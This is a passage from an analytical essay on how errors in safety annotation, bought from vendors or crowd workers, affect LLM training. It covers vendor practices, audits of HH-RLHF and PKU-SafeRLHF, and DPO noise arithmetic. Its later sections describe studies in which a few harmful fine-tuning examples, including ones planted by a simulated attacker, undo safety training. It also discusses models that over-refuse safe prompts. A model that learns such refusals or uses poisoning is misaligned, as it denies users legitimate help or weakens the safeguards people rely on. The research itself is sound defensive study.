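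The developer also has to specify what annotators are labelling. BeaverTails judges a question and its response together, so it labels a harmful question followed by a refusal as safe, while many moderation datasets treat the user's intent as part of the label. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared BeaverTails labels with its own policy, and most of the labels that changed did so because of this difference or mismatched categories.

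Ji and colleagues give the most candid account of such a process, which they went through after the work had begun. At first, their annotators judged whether a question and answer were safe and ranked the responses in a single step. The annotators and researchers disagreed about how far a factual error makes a response harmful and how a model should discuss subjects such as gun control. The researchers rejected every batch for two weeks, and much of the ranking data was unusable because the safety labels it relied on were wrong.

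The researchers then split the task in two. Annotators first decided whether each of 14 types of harm was present, then ranked the responses. Under the guidelines, factual errors counted as unsafe only if they concerned personal safety, law or morality, so a response that confused the events of January 6th with an election in Ukraine would be marked safe. Over two months, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 60–70 per cent to 88–92 per cent.

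Ji and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the yes-or-no questions and report that the two-stage process raised agreement by about 15 per cent. The annotators also had two months of practice and almost daily answers from the researchers, so the improvement can't be due to the new rule alone. Agreement among the annotators themselves was lower, at 81.7 per cent in the published dataset.

Other developers describe the same cycle in less detail. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions on edge cases and items where outside annotators and OpenAI's auditors disagreed, and then added definitions and examples to the instructions. Ghosh and colleagues ran group training every two weeks, using common discrepancies as lessons, and kept an updated list of questions and answers for annotators. Neither group reports how much agreement improved.

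For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three safety experts separately labelled 50 examples as harmful, potentially harmful or safe. They then discussed the results and refined the standard until they agreed on every ambiguous case. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.74 on a set of examples that had first received three different labels, presumably measured after these discussions. This shows that three experts can reach agreement through discussion, but not that other people would choose the same labels from the written policy alone, which is usually all a vendor's annotators have. Before sending the revised policy to a vendor, a developer should therefore test it on people who took no part in the discussions.

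## What goes wrong when annotation is bought from vendors

A safety policy often passes through several companies before annotators apply it. The developer sends it to a vendor, which may pass the work to a subcontractor or a recruiting platform. Errors can enter at every stage, including recruiting and training annotators, setting tasks, and reviewing and delivering the results, and the developer may see only the finished batch.

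Most public evidence about vendor annotation concerns general tasks, such as rating search results or writing out an expert's reasoning, rather than safety annotation. Reporters and unions have described the working conditions in detail, but vendors and developers have published very few error rates for safety annotations. The closest substitutes are a few audits of safety datasets that developers have released.

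### Why developers buy annotation

A research group can write a small dataset itself, as Zhou and colleagues did with 200 of LIMA's examples. But a developer that needs tens of thousands of examples, as Meta did for Llama 2, would have to take its own staff off other work for months to write them.

Vendors also supply languages and expertise that a developer lacks. Safety training in English carries over poorly to other languages, so people must write and check examples in many of them. For expert work, vendors now recruit well beyond the usual pool of crowd workers. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (roughly, "The ferocious AI data companies", 2026) cites a vice-president of Mercor, a company that finds professionals to write and grade training material, as saying that its recruits include PhDs from MIT and Harvard and medallists from mathematics olympiads.

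Finally, vendors can find people willing to write harmful prompts, such as requests for help with crimes. Few companies employ many people who would do this full-time. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their data, Anthropic works with several data work platforms, whose workers choose between model outputs, evaluate them, and attack the models to find safety weaknesses.

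The most expensive products vendors sell today are quite different from safety labels. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes vendors that build a copy of an application such as PowerPoint for a model to practise in, and hire consultants and designers to write the rubric that scores its slides. Huxiu reports that some rubrics have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have more than a hundred. A wrong criterion distorts the score of every response the rubric grades, not just one example as a wrong label does.

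### The brief and the companies it passes through

The developer's brief contains the policy, some examples, a quantity and a deadline. It can pass through many companies. In a March 2026 report, SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational corporations, counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) summarises these findings and adds that some contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

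Each extra company between annotators and the people who wrote the policy makes it harder for the annotators to get an answer about a rule. The BeaverTails annotators could ask Ji and colleagues questions almost daily. An annotator three contracts away from the policy's writers can't do that and will decide unclear cases alone.

Vendors often hide the client's name as well, though not always successfully. In June 2025 Business Insider reviewed 85 documents that Scale AI, then one of the largest annotation vendors, had left open to anyone with the link. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that the documents included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's chatbot, some with Google's branding still on them.

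Secrecy about the product or the purpose of the data can cause errors because the right label may depend on either. Giving the paracetamol dose printed on the packet is ordinary for a pharmacy's AI assistant but more doubtful for a children's app. The harmful answers in BeaverTails are suitable for training a classifier but not a chatbot. An annotator who knows neither the product nor the purpose can therefore follow the instructions and still produce the wrong data. This conclusion comes from reasoning about how the data works, as there is little evidence on how often such errors happen.

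Some annotators know the client very well, and a client that ends a vendor's contract loses the people who had learned how to apply its guidelines to difficult cases. Their replacements start from the written text. In April 2026 Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, announced that it was making more than 1,000 people redundant after Meta gave notice that it was ending the work there. Grace (not her real name), who had been with Sama for over a decade, told Arends that its staff did their work for Meta in Meta's own software. Workers blamed a Swedish newspaper's exposé of what Meta's smart glasses record, and neither Meta nor Sama answered Arends's request for comment.

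### Whom the vendor recruits

Developers have sometimes selected annotators by how much they produce. For its Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), Anthropic mainly hired US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later hired others on the freelancing site Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* quotes Anthropic's account that it kept the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. This procedure would keep fast workers whether or not they were careful.

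Academic practice is often no stricter. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with people who build and use adversarial prompts. Eight of them had humans evaluate or inspect the results, and most of those eight reported no specific criterion for choosing the humans. One interviewee warned that anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk may rush to earn credits. Even a small project can screen annotators with a simple test. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, researchers hired 50 speakers of those languages and kept only the annotators who passed a test.

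The best-documented failure of recruitment is Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was run to train Google's AI systems. Inc. magazine reported on it in June 2025 from internal documents and interviews with former contractors, and Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* retells the findings. The programme was supposed to employ experts in their fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of work described in the documents as spam, meaning gibberish, wrong information and chatbot-written reasoning.

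A former contributor said the work often called for advanced degrees that many of the people doing it lacked. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved submissions, said nobody verified degrees or ran background checks. Scale's platforms hired freelancers in many countries, and when spam became a problem, memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, among others. Excluding a country removes its careful annotators along with its spammers, and would make little sense for a safety dataset that needs people who know those places.

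Stricter screening of annotators does not guarantee better safety labels. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants. bianet, a Turkish news site, describes the first stage as a video interview with an AI avatar that analyses a candidate's answers and speech patterns, such as pace and filler words. PhD holders who had failed it could see no pattern in who passed. Expert knowledge helps with some safety questions. For example, a chemist can tell whether a response about explosives would work. But judging whether a user has hinted at self-harm requires close reading of the policy, a skill that a degree does not certify.

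### Training, and guidelines that change

Many annotators get little training for their work. For the Communications Workers of America's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

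The 87 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how many safety annotators lack training. A union has an interest in showing bad conditions, people with grievances may be more willing to answer its survey, and the respondents did many kinds of data work, including rating search results. Still, even if the true share were half as large, a developer could not assume that annotators had practised on its policy before labelling for it.

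Guidelines can also change during the work. A communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria worked in 2026 for a talent broker on a contract for a leading AI laboratory. She described constantly shifting rubrics and team leaders who rarely answered pleas for clarification. Some of the leaders had written "No DMs!" or "Don't tag me!" on their messaging profiles. Her colleagues worried openly that a single badly rated task or missed midnight update would end their contracts.

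Changing the guidelines is often right, as Ji and colleagues found when they split their task in two, but labels from before and after the change can end up in the same dataset. Suppose a developer first allows responses to state the dose of paracetamol printed on the packet and then, halfway through, forbids it. An annotator who follows both versions faithfully will write some responses that give the dose and some that withhold it, and a model trained on both would learn a mixture that neither version describes. A reviewer who checks each example against the guideline in force on its date would miss the inconsistency.

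### Time limits and pay per task

Many annotators have to meet a target time for each task, and more than half of the surveyed workers who had one felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they received any pay for waiting. Waiting for work gives annotators a strong reason to finish each task quickly and take the next one before someone else does.

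Soon after Victoria started on her project, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues were not paid for any that ran over. The number of workers tripled in the same period, so new tasks disappeared within seconds. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed only three hours in her last two weeks. This is one anonymous account, and bianet does not name the broker or the laboratory.

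Time limits probably do the most damage to borderline examples. Suppose annotators get four minutes per item and no pay for late ones. Nine items in ten are plainly harmful or plainly harmless and take two minutes each. The tenth resembles the question about paracetamol and takes 15 minutes with the guideline open. All ten take 33 minutes, less than the 40 the client allows, so the limit looks generous on average. But an annotator who reads the difficult item properly earns nothing for it. Guessing pays better, so annotators guess on exactly the examples that should teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

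Hurried annotators who guess when asked to write a response may often write a refusal. A one-line apology takes seconds to write, and few reviewers will mark it as dangerous, whereas careful partial help takes much longer and carries more risk for the writer. If annotators do respond this way, they would add more false refusals than violations to the data. This is speculation about incentives, and no vendor has published the data needed to test it.

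Salaried annotators face the same pressures. Grace earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month before tax for night shifts from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. She said that Meta's tracking system recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. Kings Korodi, co-founder of an advocacy group for African data workers, told Arends that productivity metrics and accuracy scores affect how much work people get and whether they keep their jobs.

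Safety work is also hard on annotators because they read and write disturbing material. In April 2026, according to bianet, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid queue time, invasive monitoring and psychological harm from evaluating unmoderated content. The settlement does not establish that the claims were true. Only 23 per cent of the surveyed US workers had health insurance from their employer. Researchers on *SEA-SafeguardBench* warned annotators about the content, let them leave if they felt uncomfortable, and paid $18 an hour. Distress could plausibly make annotators skim or abandon the worst items, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the distress.

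### Annotations written by a chatbot

An annotator who is short of time can ask a chatbot to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how often this happens. Around 1 June 2023 they paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to shorten the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. They estimated that a summary would take at least four minutes, so the pay would be at most $15 an hour. A worker who pasted the task into ChatGPT and copied the answer back in one minute would have earned $60 an hour.

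The researchers trained a classifier on summaries written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. It classified 99 per cent of held-out summaries correctly. It flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 per cent) as synthetic, or 15 (33 per cent) when the researchers required near-certainty. Keystroke records showed that five workers had typed everything without pasting, and the classifier marked all five as human, which suggests that it raised few false alarms. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from 20 to 61 per cent.

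In July 2023 Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies. Their estimates were between 33 and 35 per cent. They then assigned 720 other workers at random to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked workers, indirectly or directly, not to use a language model. Some made copying harder by showing the abstract as an image or by disabling copy and paste. The table gives the estimated share of summaries that a language model had written:

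| | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The strictest versions cut chatbot use by slightly less than half. Asking workers afterwards helped little, because only 11 of the 31 who had almost certainly used a chatbot admitted it.

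Summaries that the classifier marked as synthetic kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones did (40.1 against 31.2 per cent). They were also much more alike, scoring 45.6 on a measure of similarity, against 27.1 for the human ones. Directly asking people not to use a chatbot lowered the share of keywords kept in the summaries they wrote themselves. A developer who forbids chatbots may therefore get human text of somewhat lower quality.

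For safety data, the sameness is the bigger worry. Chatbots tend to refuse in stock phrases, and *Refuse without Refusal* found that a repeated opening led to more false refusals. A less visible problem is that a chatbot follows its own developer's safety policy, so an annotator who pastes in its refusals passes on that policy, including its mistakes, as human judgement. A developer who deliberately uses AI-written responses can at least choose the model and its instructions.

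The one-third figure is not a reliable estimate for safety annotation in 2026. The rate could be lower, because chatbots are especially good at summarising and may refuse to write the harmful prompts that vendors need. It could also be higher, because chatbots have improved a lot since 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues expected their own estimates to go out of date. The Scale documents show that workers also submitted chatbot text in paid work for a major developer, so much that supervisors were advised to screen for it with a detector called ZeroGPT. It is unclear how well that worked. A different public detector, GPTZero, caught only six of ten ChatGPT summaries when Veselovsky and colleagues tried it.

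### What gets past review

The vendor's reviewers are the last people who can stop a bad annotation before delivery. According to the former queue manager, Scale had too few of them. The manager recalled the company's allocations team "dumping" 800 spammers on one team, who then spammed all of its tasks. Many spammers got paid because catching them all was nearly impossible, and some returned after reviewers removed them, using a VPN to disguise their location.

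A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that its story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be true, because the documents describe what contributors submitted and Scale's reply concerns what Google received. Outsiders can't tell how much spam got through without knowing what share reviewers caught. For example, if a fifth of submissions were spam and reviewers caught four-fifths of it, nearly 5 per cent of the delivered data would still be spam.

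Review can also remove good annotators. The open documents that Business Insider found included spreadsheets labelling contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and others listing people who had been "mistakenly banned". Scale replied that it was investigating thoroughly and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. Ticong's retelling gives no number for the mistaken bans.

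In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Within months, TechCrunch reported that Meta had found Scale's data below the promised standard and was turning to two competitors, Mercor and Surge. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a very hostile post on casilli.fr, repeats this report and calls the deal a kind of Ponzi scheme. The post gives no error rate, no response from either company and no indication of whether any of the data concerned safety. It is weak evidence about safety annotation, although it agrees with what Meta wrote about its vendors in 2024.

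OpenAI's decision to phase out Scale is even weaker evidence. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) appeared days after Meta invested in Scale. A developer has an obvious reason not to send its instructions to a company half-owned by a rival, whatever the quality of the labels. Google, for which Scale had run the Bulba programme, also left after the deal.

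Huxiu reported in November 2026 that model developers have begun to calculate the return on purchased data, run ablations by training with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. The report gives no names or figures for this. The claim is believable, since Meta had already noticed with Llama 2 that different vendors led to very different models. An ablation lets a developer judge data without relying on the vendor's account of its quality. But a developer that measures only general ability would miss bad safety data, which shows up in the violation rate and the false refusal rate.

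A developer can also multiply the errors in data it buys. Huxiu was told that a model company may buy 100,000 items and rework them into 300,000 by changing their form, so one wrong label would appear in about three training examples. Huxiu also mentions unconfirmed talk of experts putting their names to machine-generated data. If this is true, the credentials of a vendor's recruits would be very weak evidence of the data's quality.

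### Errors in released safety data

Audits of public data give some measure of the problem, although they cover data that developers collected from crowd workers several years ago. The smallest is a single example in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023), taken from rated records that Anthropic released of people trying to draw harmful answers from its models. A user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, and the model replies with numbered steps. The rating is 1, which Liu describes as "rarely harmful" on a scale that runs up to 4, "severely harmful".

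Liu calls this an annotation error and warns that training on it as a harmless example could make a model less safe. He found it with an automatic detector and gives no error rate, so it shows only that such errors exist. It is also unclear whether the label was a mistake, because the steps in the answer are muddled and the annotator may have thought them useless instead of overlooking them. Annotation policies need to specify whether a useless attempt to help with a weapon counts as harmful.

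A much larger audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), examined Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which researchers have used to train more than 200 models. To build the "harmless" part, crowd workers tried to provoke harmful responses, without any guidelines on what counted as harm. Some asked about violent crimes and others about alphabet soup. The workers then picked the more harmful of two responses, and the other became the preferred response.

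Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred responses, a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups:

- **Acceptable (11.8 per cent).** The model declined, or explained why the subject was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5 per cent).** The response did no harm because the model failed. It produced a string of symbols, repeated the question, or said that it did not understand.
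- **Harmful (43.7 per cent).** The model answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion, and the worker preferred it because the alternative was worse.

Most of these problems came from a brief that did not define harm and a model that often produced two bad responses. The workers correctly followed the instruction to pick the worse of the two, so a vendor's reviewer who checked the labels would have approved most of them.

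The audit has two weaknesses. Its authors read the conversations themselves, with only one reader for each, so there is no figure for agreement between readers. Some of the workers' prompts were also harmless, such as one about whether time flows only forward, but none of the three groups properly fits a good answer to a harmless question. Neither problem is likely to change the main finding that plainly good refusals were a small minority.

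The data also affected models in a way that is easy to mistake for safety. Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three older models that had no earlier safety training. GPT-2 large refused 0.1 per cent of the safe prompts in *XSTest* after training on the helpful part alone, and 33.7 per cent after training on the whole dataset. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of its outputs, up from 0.1 per cent, and many of these responses said that the model did not understand the question. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they counted these expressions of confusion as refusals.

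Refusal rates also differed depending on which group a prompt mentioned. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the dataset, which consists largely of attacks, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92 per cent of safe prompts that mentioned "African American" and 20 per cent of those that mentioned "older". When the researchers removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe prompts fell for two of the three models. Checking examples one at a time would not find this problem, because no single label causes it.

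Two later audits used AI models as judges and reached quite different numbers for the same dataset:

| Source | What was checked | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues | About 4,200 preferred responses in the harmless part | The researchers | 43.7% harmful, 44.5% unhelpful |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | Preferred responses in 49,388 pairs | GPT-4o mini | 6.6% unsafe |
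| *First-Order In-Context Shapley* | Random pairs from the test portion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% with the wrong response preferred |

The gap between 43.7 and 6.6 per cent probably has more than one cause. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* may have also used the helpful part of the dataset, where few responses are dangerous, and its judge may have been more lenient. One pair in the paper shows how a label can be reasonable for helpfulness but disastrous for safety. The rejected response declines to give Senator Warren's home address, and the preferred one begins "Sure, what's your question?".

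*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the narrower question of whether the human had preferred the wrong response. A statistical method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as suspicious, and Gemini judged the label wrong in 31.5 per cent of those, compared with 18.4 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. Any two of the three models agreed on 60 to 68 per cent of pairs, and all three agreed on only 48 per cent. They differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong, so another judge could have given a figure well above or below 18.4 per cent.

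Some labels that an auditor counts as errors are correct under the policy the annotators were given. *CourtGuard* rechecked labels in PKU-SafeRLHF against a stricter set of rules. More than 28 annotators had produced the original labels with help from AI tools. Most of the labels that changed were for borderline responses that gave dangerous facts in a neutral tone. The original annotators had judged whether a response avoided enabling harm, while under the new rules the facts themselves could count as help. A developer that buys such a dataset and applies its own policy would find the same kind of "errors", and the vendor could fairly say that its annotators had done what the client asked.

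## What wrong labels do to the trained model

How much wrong labels harm the trained model depends on the training method, the share of errors, and whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn. An audit can estimate how many labels are wrong, but not how much harm they do.

### How one error acts

SFT moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, so the model gives wrong responses about as often as annotators wrote them. If 5 per cent of the training responses to requests for a deadly dose state one, the model will learn to state one roughly 5 per cent of the time. A developer who tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, can miss these errors because most of the training responses were correct. A product that samples its responses will still show the errors to some users.

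In DPO, the typical error is a swapped pair, in which the label marks the worse response as the better one. The loss then pushes the model towards the worse response and away from the better one. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model orders differently from their labels, so swapped pairs gain influence as the model learns the correctly labelled pairs.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed a concentration of this kind in *CompassDPO*. They measured the share of each batch's gradient that came from the 30 per cent of pairs with the largest gradients. That share rose during training, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell. Some high-weight pairs are correct but hard, so a developer can't identify swapped pairs by weight alone.

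### The arithmetic of swapped pairs

Suppose that people who read the policy correctly would prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and that annotators swap a share $e$ of the pairs at random. A label then favours A in two cases: the true preference was for A and nobody swapped it, or it was for B and somebody did. The model therefore learns

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p + e(1-2p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

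$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The swaps multiply the preference probability's distance from one half by $1-2e$. With $e = 0.2$ and $p = 0.9$, the model learns a probability of 0.74. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, fall by roughly half, from 2.20 to 1.05. DPO's loss is lowest when $\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$ equals these log-odds. With Meta's $\beta$ of 0.1, full training would therefore shift the log-probability difference between the two responses by about 22 on correct labels and about 10 on the noisy ones.

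The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much extra data makes up for wrong labels. The last column of the table shows how many noisy pairs would show which of two options is preferred as reliably as 1,000 correctly labeled pairs. The estimate treats the pairs as independent answers to one question, which is simpler than real training.

| Share swapped | Learned preference ($p = 0.9$) | Log-odds | Pairs needed to match 1,000 correct ones |
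|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | about 2,600 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | about 5,900 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | about 15,600 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | about 67,700 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

Rates in the middle of the table are realistic. The BeaverTails annotators agreed on which response was less harmful 60.9 per cent of the time. If every pair had a right answer and the annotators erred independently, each would have been wrong about 27 per cent of the time. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites an estimate of 19 to 37 per cent for crowd workers on general questions.

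A developer who knows $e$ can try to undo its effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual correction, called robust DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

The second term is the loss with the labels reversed. Subtracting it cancels, on average, the contribution of the swapped pairs. The denominator is the same shrinking factor as above, and it reaches zero at $e = 0.5$, where the labels contain no information. The formula removes the bias, but it magnifies chance variation as $e$ grows because it doesn't restore the lost information.

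### Errors that follow a pattern

All of this assumes that annotators swap every pair with the same probability. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item, from systematic errors, which consistently depart from the intended meaning. A tired annotator who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, while a vendor team that reads every question about paracetamol as a request for a suicide method makes a systematic one.

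That team has an error rate of 100 per cent on questions about paracetamol. With $e = 1$, the formula gives $q = 1-p$, so a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.1. Ten times as many examples from the same team would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer. The overall error rate might still look excellent, because if such questions make up 1 per cent of the dataset, the misreading adds only one percentage point to it.

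A model can learn a systematic labelling error because the error correlates with something in the prompt. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022) describes how annotators of CoNLL, a standard dataset for finding names in text, often labelled sports teams as locations. Because such errors follow a pattern, they are easier to trace and fix than scattered ones. Models can also learn the habits of individual annotators. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) showed on three language datasets that models could recognise annotators who had written many of the examples, and that models scored higher when the input identified who had written each example.

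The strongest argument for putting quality before quantity is that more data from the same team averages out its slips but not its misreadings. This applies only to buying more of the same data, because correct examples from another source can outweigh a misreading. If the mistaken team supplies 30 per cent of the paracetamol pairs, $e$ is 0.3 for those questions and the model still favours the correct answer. If it supplies 60 per cent, the model favours the wrong one.

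Random errors don't always average out, because they tend to be more common on difficult items. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) accounts for this with a training loss in which the chance of a swapped label depends on the item. Suppose annotators swap the labels on 2 per cent of clear pairs and 40 per cent of borderline ones, and one pair in ten is borderline. The overall error rate is only 5.8 per cent, but the model learns very little from the borderline pairs.

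### Swapping labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested how the rate of label errors affects a small model with 770 million parameters on summarising Reddit posts and answering general requests. They trained a larger model on human preferences and treated its judgements as correct. The larger model labelled pairs of the small model's responses, and they then corrupted the labels at rates from 5 to 50 per cent. After DPO, they measured how often the larger model preferred the small model's new responses to its responses before DPO.

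Below an error rate of 30 per cent, each additional 10 points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still helped at 45 per cent and became harmful only when the labels were pure chance, as the formula predicts. Swaps that were more likely when the two responses were close in quality did about the same damage at the same error rate.

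Gao and colleagues then removed the pairs whose two responses had close scores. When errors were more common on close pairs, this improved the results even though it discarded over half the data. It didn't help when labels were swapped purely at random, because the remaining pairs contained the same share of errors, and the strictest filter removed so much data that it made the results worse. The method relied on the larger model's scores to decide which pairs were close, and a developer has no such perfect judge. Neither task involved a safety policy.

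Liu and colleagues ran the equivalent test on safety labels. They trained Pythia, an older 2.8-billion-parameter model, on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF after swapping a fixed share of the labels. The table shows the percentage of responses that one automatic judge classified as unsafe, which was 73.3 per cent before training.

| Share swapped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
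|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.1 | 57.8 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 60.8 | 59.0 | 19.9 | 17.0 |
| 20% | 66.3 | 60.9 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| 30% | 69.1 | 65.7 | 32.0 | 22.1 |

With 30 per cent of the labels swapped, ordinary DPO lost about three-quarters of its safety gain. The method mattered more than the labels, though, since CompassDPO with 30 per cent swapped did far better than ordinary DPO with none swapped. CompassDPO limits the influence of pairs with very high losses. For a few pairs that strongly contradict what the model has learned so far, it also mixes in the loss for the reversed label. Dr. DPO instead guards against unrepresentative training data.

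The data with no swaps still contain whatever errors the original annotators made, so the table shows the effect of additional errors. A second judge rated far fewer responses unsafe, and its unsafe rate for ordinary DPO fell slightly at 10 per cent swaps before rising at 20 and 30, so the effect of small error rates may be hard to detect in a single run. Random swaps are the easiest kind of error for CompassDPO to handle, because it relies on the model having learned the right order from most of the data. If a whole vendor team misread a rule, the model would learn the misreading first and might then discount the few correct pairs.

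A third test, in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), produced a similar decline. Judges preferred a model trained with swapped labels to one trained with clean labels 45.9 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of labels were swapped, and 34.5 per cent of the time when 30 per cent were. Robust DPO recovered only part of the loss, even though it was given the true error rate. The paper's proposed method beat clean-label DPO at every error rate, so part of its advantage must come from something other than correcting wrong labels.

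### Wrong answers in supervised fine-tuning

A small share of harmful answers in the fine-tuning data can undo a model's safety training. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmless Alpaca instructions mixed with 1 to 9 per cent harmful examples. After ordinary SFT, the models often complied with harmful requests at every ratio. *DataRx* found that adding randomly chosen safety examples as a remedy gave highly inconsistent results.

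More data can make the damage from harmful examples worse. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) kept the harmful share of the dataset constant while increasing its size. After ordinary SFT, the share of harmful responses rose from 16.2 per cent with 1,000 examples to 38.7 per cent with 1,500, 55.7 per cent with 2,000 and 63.2 per cent with 2,500. The harmful examples did not cancel each other out because they all taught the model to comply. The study simulates an attacker who plants the examples, but training would treat a vendor's mislabelled answers to harmful requests the same way.

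The share of bad examples matters as well as their number. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images produced 20.6 per cent unsafe outputs when the full training set had 7.94 million images and 26.2 per cent when it had 1 million. However, a generator trained on no unsafe images still produced 16.6 per cent unsafe outputs, and language models may behave differently from image generators.

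In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran the most direct test of how much bad data a language model can tolerate. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of advice about coding, finance, health or law, with between 10 and 90 per cent of the answers wrong. Three experts had classified the answers as correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. Another model graded each fine-tuned model's answers to 100 new questions in the same field.

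The paper concludes that performance and safety drop dramatically when only 10 per cent of the data is wrong, and warns of steep deterioration beyond 10 to 25 per cent. Its own tables contradict this. They give the following numbers of dangerous answers out of about 100:

| Wrong examples | Finance, obvious errors | Health, obvious errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
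| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 75% | 51 | 51 | 37 | 9 |
| 90% | 72 | 71 | 87 | 76 |

The sharp rise came when most of the data was wrong. With 10 per cent wrong, the number of finance answers graded excellent fell from 89 to 16. But it was 14 with 25 per cent wrong and 17 with 50 per cent, so the wrong answers were probably not responsible for the fall. Fine-tuning may have taught the model a plainer style. A model fine-tuned on entirely correct data could have tested this, but the "100 per cent correct" point is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning.

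The tables may also understate the harm from errors. Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, which could explain why a minority of wrong examples had almost no measured effect. The training data was professional advice, not responses labelled under a safety policy, and GPT-4o already had safety training that the correct examples did nothing to weaken. The study therefore doesn't establish that 25 per cent of safety labels can be wrong without harm. Ouyang and Jin also work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and so has an interest in developers worrying about errors.

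### A small clean set and a large noisy one

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* contains a comparison much closer to the choice a developer faces. The researchers used DPO to train versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B whose safety training had been removed. One dataset contained the 10,931 pairs that passed the GPT-4o mini filter, and the other contained 45,175 pairs built from BeaverTails with the original human labels. Each run trained on about 80 per cent of its dataset.

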